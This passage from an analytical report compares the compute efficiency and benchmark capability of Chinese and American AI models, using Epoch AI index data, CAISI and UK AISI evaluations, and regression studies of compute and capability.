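| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.7 | +7.8 | −0.2 | +2.2 | Level with Kimi K2 Thinking |
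| GLM-4.7 | −1.9 | +5.3 | −2.6 | −0.1 | Slightly behind DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.8 | +7.2 | −0.7 | +2.0 | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 38% more compute |
| gpt-oss-120b, for comparison | −5.0 | +3.7 | −4.2 | −2.7 | Behind Qwen3's July Thinking version |

Differences of one or two points mean little here, because a typical interval extends from about three points below a model's score to six or seven above it. The starting models' scores are uncertain too. GPT-4's interval extends to 134.0, eight points above its central score, and using that upper end as the starting point would eliminate nearly every margin in the GPT-4 column. These are probably 90% intervals, which is how Epoch AI labels the intervals in its September 2026 data.

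### Keeping pace with R1

R1 scored 7.9 points higher than the prediction from GPT-4. Its May version, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 beat that prediction by 7.2 to 7.8 points. DeepSeek gained a large margin in January 2025, which it and Moonshot then kept but did not widen, so the four later models land within a point of the prediction from R1 at sixfold progress. At threefold progress they all beat it, but only by 0.3 to 2.2 points.

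The estimated rate of progress depends on the starting point, even among DeepSeek's own models. From R1 to Kimi K2.5, the score rose by 8.4 points in just over a year. The extra compute accounts for about two of those points, and the rest implies roughly fivefold progress a year. Starting from V3, which came out less than a month before R1, the same calculation gives about 21-fold progress. The difference comes from the reasoning that DeepSeek added between V3 and R1.

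Reasoning also explains much of the margin over the prediction based on GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, models that don't reason have improved by 6 points a year since September 2024, compared with 14 for the best score on the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and connects this with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. A prediction based on a 2023 model is therefore likely to underestimate a good reasoning model from any country.

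In the table, gpt-oss-120b scored 3.7 points above the prediction based on GPT-4, and GPT-5 scored nearly three points above it. Among models that answer directly, Llama 4 Maverick was 1.6 points above the prediction and Google's Gemma 3 27B almost exactly matched it. Anyone using that prediction in 2025 would have underestimated American reasoning models too, though by less than they would have underestimated the best Chinese models.

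### Mixed results within the same families

Alibaba's April version of Qwen3 is the clearest early example of a Chinese model that was less efficient than an earlier one. It came out three months after R1, used 37% more compute and got the same score. R1's May version then beat it with less compute. Qwen3 scored nine points higher than Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from the same month that used slightly less compute, but the older R1 also beat Scout by about as much.

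In July, Alibaba released two versions of the same Qwen3 model. The Thinking version reasons at length and scored 145.8, six points more than the April model. The Instruct version answers directly and scored 139.1, slightly less than the April model. Since the versions share the same listed compute, the gain must come from post-training and the additional reasoning it enabled. Extra compute could not explain the gain, because six points would require almost five times as much compute at the usual slope. DeepSeek gained nearly seven points in the same way when it turned V3 into R1. The July Thinking version is the only release in the table that scores above the prediction from R1 at sixfold progress, by about one point, which is well within the error.

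Qwen3-Max used about three times as much compute as the July Thinking version and scored 0.9 points less, but the July Instruct version is probably the fairer comparison because Epoch AI tested the version called Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Qwen3-Max scored 5.8 points higher than July Instruct. The slope predicts a gain of 4.5 points from the extra compute, and two months of sixfold annual progress add another 1.2, for a total of 5.7. This is the only pair of models in the table that tests the effect of a large increase in compute within one Chinese developer's models. The close agreement could still be luck, because the compute figure is speculative and Qwen3-Max's interval is almost twenty points wide.

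Kimi K2 also looks better in a like-for-like comparison. It misses the prediction from R1 by two points, but R1 reasons at length and K2 doesn't. If the prediction starts from V3, K2 passes by four points, because it scored 7.5 points more than V3 with about 10% less compute. DeepSeek had already made over half of this improvement by March 2025, when it released a revised V3 with the same listed compute and a score of 137.2. If the prediction starts from that version, K2 passes by only 1.7 points. In the October 2025 edition, K2 scored lower than the March version of V3, so it would have failed.

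DeepSeek-V3.1 has the second-worst result against R1, but its score may be too low. V3.1 scored 138.9 in August 2025, and V3.2-Exp, an experimental successor with almost the same compute, scored 145.2 in September. DeepSeek had found that V3.2-Exp performed about as well as the last version of V3.1. Either DeepSeek improved V3.1 by several points after August, or the August version's score is too low. The interval for V3.1 extends to 150.7, which includes V3.2-Exp's score. Without the V3.1 result, DeepSeek's reasoning models form a fairly smooth series that follows sixfold progress from R1.

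Zhipu's models were consistently somewhat less efficient than DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. GLM-4.6 scored nearly four points less than V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek had released a day earlier and trained with slightly less compute. GLM-4.6's interval spans 14 points, however, so its exact position is uncertain. GLM-4.7 scored about three points more than GLM-4.6 but still 1.9 points less than V3.2. Efficiency therefore can't be predicted just from the fact that a model comes from a Chinese laboratory.

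### American models with known or estimated compute

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is the best American comparison because it is open-weight, it reasons at length, and Epoch AI labels its compute figure "Confident". It used almost the same compute as Qwen3's July Thinking version, which came out eleven days earlier, but scored five points lower. At the usual slope, OpenAI would have needed about 3.6 times as much compute to close that gap.

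The two intervals overlap between 142.3 and 148.0. If the errors are independent, the true difference could be about eight points more favourable to gpt-oss-120b than the measured one, so the true gap could be zero. The April version of Qwen3 scored about one point less than gpt-oss-120b, and their intervals overlap almost completely. K2 Thinking and V3.2 came out three to four months after gpt-oss-120b and scored about five to six points higher. Sixfold progress would account for roughly two of those points. These scores show only that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were probably more efficient than OpenAI was with this model.

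There is a similar gap among models that answer directly. The March version of V3 scored 4.1 points more than Llama 4 Maverick, which came out less than two weeks later. V3 used 50% more compute than Maverick, which would account for about 1.6 of those points.

The compute figures for the largest American models are third-party estimates, and they do not fit a single relation with capability. GPT-4.5 used 3.8e26 FLOP and scored 137.7, more than 13 points below the prediction from GPT-4 at sixfold progress. Grok 4 used even more compute and scored 7 points below its prediction. GPT-5 used less than a fifth of GPT-4.5's compute but scored 12 points higher.

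Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out within a month of each other. If their compute figures are right, Grok 4 used 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 2.6 points lower. Converting the score difference into compute as well makes GPT-5 about 15 times as compute-efficient. That gap between two American developers is larger than any gap between the Chinese models and gpt-oss-120b. Both compute figures are speculative, so the real difference could be much smaller.

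### The implied yearly rate

Another way to measure efficiency is to find a newer model that matches an older one and calculate how fast the required compute must have fallen:

implied yearly rate = (reference compute / new compute)^(1/years)

Kimi K2 Thinking came out 0.70 years after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored higher with 4.2e24 FLOP instead of 3.3e25:

(3.3e25 / 4.2e24)^(1/0.70) ≈ 19

This suggests 19-fold yearly progress, three times the sixfold estimate. R1's May version also matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but after only 93 days, or 0.255 years:

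(3.3e25 / 4.0e24)^(1/0.255) ≈ 4,000

A 4,000-fold yearly gain in training efficiency is implausible. The results differ so much because the formula raises nearly equal compute ratios, of about eight, to different powers.

Short gaps between releases also magnify errors. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used half as much compute as estimated, the rate from K2 Thinking falls from 19 to 7, and the rate from R1's May version falls from 4,000 to about 260. If the compute estimate is right but Anthropic had released Claude a month earlier, the rate from R1's May version would be about 530. Release dates are partly commercial decisions, so a one-month shift need not reflect any difference in training methods.

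An inefficient reference model causes a more basic problem. Suppose the reference used k times as much compute as the best methods of its day required, and the true yearly rate is g. After t years, a developer using the best methods needs less compute by a factor of k × g^t, and the formula gives:

implied yearly rate = g × k^(1/t)

With k = 5 and g = 6, the implied rate is 3,750 after three months, 30 after one year and still about 8 after five years. The formula treats a difference that existed from the start as if it had developed since the reference model's release.

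This accounts for both results above. If true progress is sixfold and each model gets credit for the points by which it beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, k is about 5.4 for R1's May version and about 5.6 for K2 Thinking. The rates of 4,000 and 19 therefore reflect a gap that hardly changed between May and November. That gap could be due to better methods at DeepSeek and Moonshot, inefficient training at Anthropic or an overestimate of Claude's compute.

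GPT-4.5 is an even worse reference. Kimi K2 beat it 135 days later with less than a hundredth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 490,000 a year. Comparing OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4.5 gives a factor of about 22,000. Both figures are so high mostly because GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its compute.

The formula is also misleading when the new model scores much higher than the reference. K2 Thinking scored almost six points higher than R1 but used 20% more compute, so the formula gives a rate below one, which would imply that methods had got worse. A useful comparison needs two models with similar scores, released at least a year or two apart, and a reference that was efficient for its time. No pair in the table meets all these conditions.

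### The lag behind the American frontier

Analysts often describe the Chinese position in months instead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025. In May 2026, it put the lag for the period since January 2026 at four months. One analyst estimates that Kimi K3 trails by 4.4 to 5.3 months.

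These figures don't show that China's lag fell from seven months to four. The seven-month average covers a longer period and includes closed Chinese models, while the other two cover only open-weight models. The change from three months to four is small, and Epoch AI's refitting of the index could have contributed to it.

The lag in months also depends on how it is measured. The May 2026 update gives an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to rise eight points. The two averages probably differ because the frontier advances in jumps, so the time since a closed model first reached a given score need not match the gap in points on a given day. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first American model in Epoch AI's May 2026 data to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came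 out five months earlier and scored 153.5.

A steady lag does not test compute efficiency because it does not account for the compute each model used. At the usual slope, an eight-point gap corresponds to about 7.7 times as much compute. If the leading American model used eight times as much compute as its Chinese rival, the two developers were about equally efficient, but if it used 80 times as much, the Chinese developer was about ten times as efficient. The lag would be the same in both cases, and the compute used for the leading American models is mostly unknown.

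The lag can also stay constant while efficiency changes, because faster growth in American compute could offset Chinese efficiency gains. A shorter lag might equally come from more compute, as when Moonshot roughly doubled its pre-training between K2 and K2.5. Without knowing anyone's compute, a government could still use the lag to forecast when a Chinese model will reach a given score.

### Recent releases without a compute figure or a score

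The highest-scoring Chinese models in the May 2026 edition can't be used to test compute-based estimates because Epoch AI lists no compute figures for them. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, both slightly more than GPT-5, and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9.

With R1 as the baseline and sixfold progress, the predicted score matches K2.6's at about 7.6e24 FLOP, 30% more than K2.5's listed compute. K2.6 beat the prediction if Moonshot used less than that, but if it used no more than for K2.5, the margin would be about one point, which is too small to count as another surprise. For Qwen 3.6 Max, the matching compute is about 5.2e24 FLOP, and Alibaba's previous Max model probably used well over that.

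Qwen 3.5 Flash, a much smaller model released in February 2026, might be a stronger exception. It scored 144.9, the same as Qwen3-Max. Its full name includes "35B-A3B", which by Alibaba's convention means 35 billion parameters with 3 billion active. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, pre-training took about 6.5e23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the estimate for Qwen3-Max. The score predicted from R1 would then be about 141, four points below the actual score. The two would match only if Alibaba had used nearly 100 trillion tokens. A likely explanation for the gap is that the model learned from a larger one, as Alibaba's small Qwen3 models had.

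DeepSeek-V4's score is missing, but it can be predicted from the model's known compute. Assuming sixfold progress since R1, V4-Pro should score about 152.6 and V4-Flash about 147.3. Assuming threefold progress, they should score about 149.2 and 143.9. Given the usual width of the intervals, V4-Pro would have to score in the high 150s to be a clear exception like R1.

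## Independent tests of the developers' benchmark claims

V4-Pro was about two months behind the leading American models according to DeepSeek's own benchmark results, but about eight months behind according to a US government evaluation that included unpublished tests. Whether V4-Pro beat its compute-based estimate depends on which figure is used. Independent tests are more favorable to the Chinese models of 2025, at least in comparisons with an American model that had similar training compute.

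### The 2025 models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1's May version and V3.1) and four American ones. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and other government agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

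In December, CAISI (2025) added Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the models solved.

| Test | Subject | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 | 42.6 | 63.0 |
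| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 87.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

On the ECI, K2 Thinking scored about five points higher than gpt-oss-120b with slightly less compute. If CAISI tested the same version of gpt-oss, its results support that lead. K2 Thinking did better on seven of the eight tests, by 11 to 14 points in software engineering, science and both mathematics competitions. Even V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six tests, although its ECI score is two points lower. This adds to the suspicion that V3.1's ECI score is too low.

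R1's results are less impressive. It scores within a point of gpt-oss-120b on the ECI, but CAISI found it 17 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and 33 behind on Cybench. R1 was ahead only on the two knowledge tests and, barely, on GPQA. The surplus that surprised people in January 2025 was therefore concentrated in answering questions, and would have looked smaller on tasks that require many steps and the use of tools. The comparison puts R1 at some disadvantage, since gpt-oss came out seven months later, after developers had put a lot of work into such tasks.

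DeepSeek's models also improved quickly at these tasks. Between R1 and V3.1, DeepSeek's score rose from 25% to 55% on SWE-bench Verified and from 17% to 40% on Cybench, but by only 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI lists almost the same training compute for both models, so the implied efficiency gain over those seven months is very large on the first two benchmarks and very small on MMLU-Pro.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the eight-month lag

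CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks from five domains. Two were held out, meaning the developer could not have trained on the questions. One is PortBench, an unpublished benchmark built by CAISI in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The other is a non-public set of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of abstract puzzles. The foundation calls this set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles.

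| Test | Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 (partly estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
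| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | — | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| Combined score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

V4-Pro matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics and on FrontierScience, but scored 14 to 17 points lower on the hacking test and both held-out tests.

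CAISI calculates the combined score with a simpler relative of the ECI formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

Unlike the ECI formula, this one has a separate difficulty for each task and the same slope for all tasks. CAISI then rescales capability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads V4-Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

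To estimate the lag, CAISI fitted this model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, then drew one trend line through the best American models over time and another through the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line reaches a given level roughly eight months after the American one. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

The result depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It weights the five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test it lists, so that test apparently counts as much as all three mathematics competitions combined. Opus 4.6 leads V4-Pro by about five points in a plain average of the nine percentages, and by almost eight when the domains are weighted equally. CAISI's choice is reasonable, since three similar mathematics tests shouldn't count three times, but another reasonable choice would have produced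 a shorter lag.

CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that Zhipu's June 2026 model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Some of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six probably comes from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4-Pro on every test given to both, except the hacking test, where it scored seven points higher. The listed results for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro had done badly.

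### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Other indices show a much smaller gap. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that V4-Pro trails by 2.2 months and GLM-5.2 by 3.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular weighted average of benchmarks. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench, 3% below Anthropic's best score of 83.4.

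The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, argues that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and it doesn't adjust for the difficulty of each benchmark. A small percentage gap can also mean a large difference in ability when the remaining questions are the hardest. After Artificial Analysis revised the index's tests, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. New American models explain part of that gap, but Chinese models also did somewhat worse on the added tests. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is towards the long end of the available estimates, though close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI gives for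 Chinese models since 2023.

A more serious objection is that CAISI belongs to one of the two rival governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 evaluation by announcing that "American AI dominates". CAISI's independence within the government is also in doubt. In a letter to Lutnick, Congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that the administration had ousted one CAISI director after four days and that another had resigned after three months. He also cited reports that the White House had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. If officials choose which assessments to publish, the published ones may be unrepresentative even if each is accurate.

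This objection has several replies. CAISI states that it fixed its set of tests before it saw the results. It ran V4-Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. It also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4-Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Since the weights are public, anyone can repeat the public part of the evaluation.

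Outsiders can't repeat PortBench, however, so the best check on CAISI's held-out results is whether other people's private tests agree. *How far behind are open models*, an article on LessWrong, compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. One caveat in the article is that testers sometimes run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies may serve a degraded version. Degraded hosting can't explain CAISI's results for V4-Pro or GLM-5.2, because CAISI hosted both models itself.

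### Kimi K3 on Moonshot's tests and on others

Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks test vision or agent tasks. None covers cybersecurity, and none is a demanding test of mathematics.

K3 did much worse in both of those fields when outsiders tested it. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original math problems that can take specialists hours or days. Only 12 of the problems in its main tiers are public, according to Our World in Data, so it is close to a held-out test for Chinese developers. scaling01 reports that K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, in Epoch AI's preliminary results. On Tier 4, the hardest set, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic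 solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

GPT-5.2 Pro's original score of 31% on Tier 4 isn't comparable with K3's 39%, because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has seen 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which is a reason to doubt it as an independent test. But Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 5 of those 28, compared with 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI, so OpenAI's access evidently wasn't the source of that model's score.

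CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested K3's cybersecurity capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. K3 still beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

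Outside tests don't always lower K3's standing. K3 placed first in a human-preference ranking of web-page design, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. It matches the best American models in some kinds of coding but is far behind them in research mathematics and hacking.

### Why the results differ

A developer's benchmark score can be higher than an independent tester's because the test questions were in the training data, the developer trained the model for popular benchmarks, the two parties used different settings, or the model is weak in areas the developer didn't report.

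Different test settings probably explain most of the disagreement over SWE-bench Verified scores. Techyon's *Analyzing the Performance Gap* lists V4-Pro at 80.6%, apparently DeepSeek's own figure, while CAISI measured 74%. Codesota's *DeepSeek-V3.1* gives 66.0% for V3.1, while CAISI measured 54.8%. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', likely because of its instructions, agent software and token limit. It applies the same limit to American models, so the 11-point gap for V3.1 is weak evidence about DeepSeek's honesty. But comparing DeepSeek's 80.6% with the 79% that CAISI measured for Opus 4.6 would wrongly put V4-Pro ahead.

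Test settings can also favour the model. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a custom prompt from Zhipu that tells the model how to format its answer. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

If a model trained on leaked test questions, its score should fall sharply from a public test to a similar held-out one. V4-Pro falls from 74% on SWE-bench Verified to 44% on PortBench, and GLM-5.2 falls from 75% to 42%. Among the American models, GPT-5.5 falls by only three points, but GPT-5.4 mini falls from 73% to 41%, about as much as V4-Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 falls from 87% to 61%. Either leaked questions helped all of these models about equally, or PortBench separates strong models better than SWE-bench Verified does. The second explanation seems more likely, and CAISI does not claim to have found leaked questions in DeepSeek's training data.

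Training for popular benchmarks is harder to detect. A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a well-known test without using its questions. WeirdML, a private benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, gives some evidence of this. Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly caught up with DeepSeek on WeirdML but not with o1, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* On the ECI, which relies mostly on well-known tests, Qwen3's July Thinking version was already three points ahead of o1. scaling01 lists such training among the possible reasons for the fast Chinese progress on the Artificial Analysis index, whose tests are public and easy to train for.

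Developers can also get a flattering result without special training by choosing which tests to report. DeepSeek's report makes V4-Pro look roughly level with the leading American models, but CAISI found the largest gaps on tests that the report leaves out.

K3 attempted the cybersecurity tasks and failed at the hardest stages, so real weakness is the best explanation for its results there. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause. K3 also struggles with research mathematics, so the weakness isn't confined to subjects outside coding and mathematics. The weakness varies among Chinese models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months old, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

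### The effect on a compute-based estimate

Whether V4-Pro shows a surplus over its predicted score depends on whether DeepSeek's tests or CAISI's are used. The ECI score predicted from R1 and V4-Pro's compute is 152.6 assuming sixfold yearly progress and 149.2 assuming threefold. CAISI puts the model level with GPT-5, which scores 150. DeepSeek's results put it level with models released six months after GPT-5, which would be about 157 if scores rise 14 points a year.

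| Source of the results | Approximate ECI equivalent | Against sixfold progress | Against threefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's report | 157 | +4 | +8 |
| CAISI | 150 | −3 | +1 |

The seven points between the two rows correspond to a sixfold difference in compute. These conversions are rough, because CAISI's scale isn't the ECI and the frontier doesn't advance evenly. But an analyst using DeepSeek's report would conclude that V4-Pro was another exception like R1, while one using CAISI's results would conclude that it was about as capable as its compute predicts.

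K3 shows a smaller effect of the same kind. scaling01 first estimated K3's ECI score at 158.3 from the Artificial Analysis index, then calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from individual benchmarks that included FrontierMath. If Moonshot trained K3 on about 30 trillion tokens, the prediction from R1 at sixfold progress is about 157. The two scores fall on either side of this prediction, and both differences are well within the error.

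A compute-based estimate predicts general capability, so a high score in one field doesn't refute it. Developers can concentrate their data and post-training on a few fields. With the same total compute, the model then exceeds the estimate by more in those fields and exceeds it by less, or falls short of it, in others. K2 Thinking scored 11 points higher than gpt-oss in competition mathematics but almost 10 points lower on Cybench. A government mainly worried about hacking would have learned little about K2 Thinking's hacking ability from its compute or its mathematics scores.

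## Statistical studies of compute and capability across many models

Regressions over hundreds of models suggest that compute-based estimates usually aren't accurate to within three or four points, so it probably doesn't matter whether V4-Pro scored four points above its estimate or three points below it. Two models that one developer releases in the same year can easily differ tenfold in how efficiently they turn compute into benchmark scores. People who make these estimates adjust for release dates using yearly rates of algorithmic progress from similar studies. These rates range from about twofold to sixtyfold, largely because the studies measure different things.

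### Scores explained by compute, date and developer

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modelled each one's score on MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge, as follows:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

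The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing. This form keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures what one company does consistently better, including its data and its use of stronger models as teachers. The remainder is everything else about the individual model.

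Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)

The period effect for the last third of the sample is 0.69, which means that developers in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to reach the scores of late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold progress a year. But the effect had already reached 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress after early 2024. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that this kind of regression is poorly suited to measuring a yearly rate.

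Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to scale, using a regression to divide gains among their sources. For example, the log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The regression attributes +2.9 to additional compute, +0.7 to shared progress and +0.3 to OpenAI's advantage over Meta, and subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicts.

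Across the whole sample, though, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and almost half remains unexplained even after accounting for date and developer. Both results can be true because the compute of the best models grew about 5,000-fold, which outweighs every difference in efficiency. Compute is a good guide to capability when one model used a thousand times as much as another, but a much weaker one when models are within a factor of three or four of each other, as the Chinese flagships from V3 to V4-Pro all are.

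### DeepSeek's estimated efficiency

The regression estimates that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, the lowest figure for any of the ten named companies. Meta's is about 4.8 and Microsoft's is about 60. Given the standard error, DeepSeek's figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8, so the data don't show that it was more efficient than small developers.

The estimate of 2.3 is probably too low because of an error in the compute data. Mertens and colleagues list V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6e25, rather than 3.3e24, apparently because they counted its total parameters instead of its active ones. This overstates V3's compute eighteenfold and makes it look less efficient by the same factor. If every DeepSeek model in the sample had the same error, the corrected estimate would be about 40. The sample probably also includes older dense DeepSeek models, which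 the error wouldn't affect, so the true figure is likely between 2.3 and 40.

The error also weakens one of the study's checks. Compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, so Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those models. V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute still appears to contribute the most, adding 1.5 to the log-odds since Llama 2 70B. Using 3.3e24 FLOP for V3 and the same slope, the contribution falls to about 0.5, or a quarter of the total rise. GPT-4.5's compute may be overstated too, because the study's figure is ten times Epoch AI's. Using Epoch AI's figure would reduce the contribution of scale from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the 2.5 rise in log-odds. The conclusion about scale therefore seems sound for GPT-4.5 but not for V3.

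A different caution applies to Microsoft's figure of 60, because the regression doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Epoch AI's 2026 article *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions Microsoft's Phi series as a good example of what such data can achieve.

### How unusual an efficient release is

Mertens and colleagues found that, after controlling for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. This spread covers the ten named developers. It is the study's most useful number for judging a single release, because it describes the error that remains when someone estimating a model's capability already knows who made it, when, and with how much compute.

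If the errors are symmetrical, the middle 80% of models lie within a factor of √41, or 6.4, of their predicted efficiency. A model with an expected score of 50% would then usually score between 35% and 65%. If the errors are also normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, about one model in 18 would perform as if it had at least ten times its actual compute. The most efficient of thirty releases would typically look about twenty times as efficient as predicted.

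V3 outscored Llama 3.1-405B with less than a tenth of the compute. By this standard, that result was unusual but should not overturn the method, particularly since people noticed V3 because it was the most striking of many releases. A run of efficient flagships from the same developers would be stronger evidence, since luck and one-off choices should average out across several models.

The 41-fold spread probably overstates the error for flagship models. The sample includes many small and specialised models, and MMLU-Pro is only one test, whereas the ECI averages over many. Errors in the compute figures, like the one for V3, widen the spread further. For the Chinese releases since R1, the gaps between actual scores and those predicted from R1 had a standard deviation of only about two ECI points around their average, equivalent to a factor of 1.7 in compute. But those models come from a handful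 of developers and several are versions of one another, so this figure would understate the error for a model from an unfamiliar company.

Predictions for a single field are worse. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the spread grows from 41-fold to 186-fold, possibly because some developers trained their models specifically for mathematics.

These results don't directly cover R1 or its successors. The sample ends in March 2025, before Qwen3's release, and excludes ten reasoning models because their developers don't report how much compute the models use while answering. Reasoning raised R1's score far more than would be expected from the small amount of training compute it required, so a regression that included reasoning models would need a separate term for reasoning.

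### Capability as a function of compute and date

The sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated comes from a model with two parts:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

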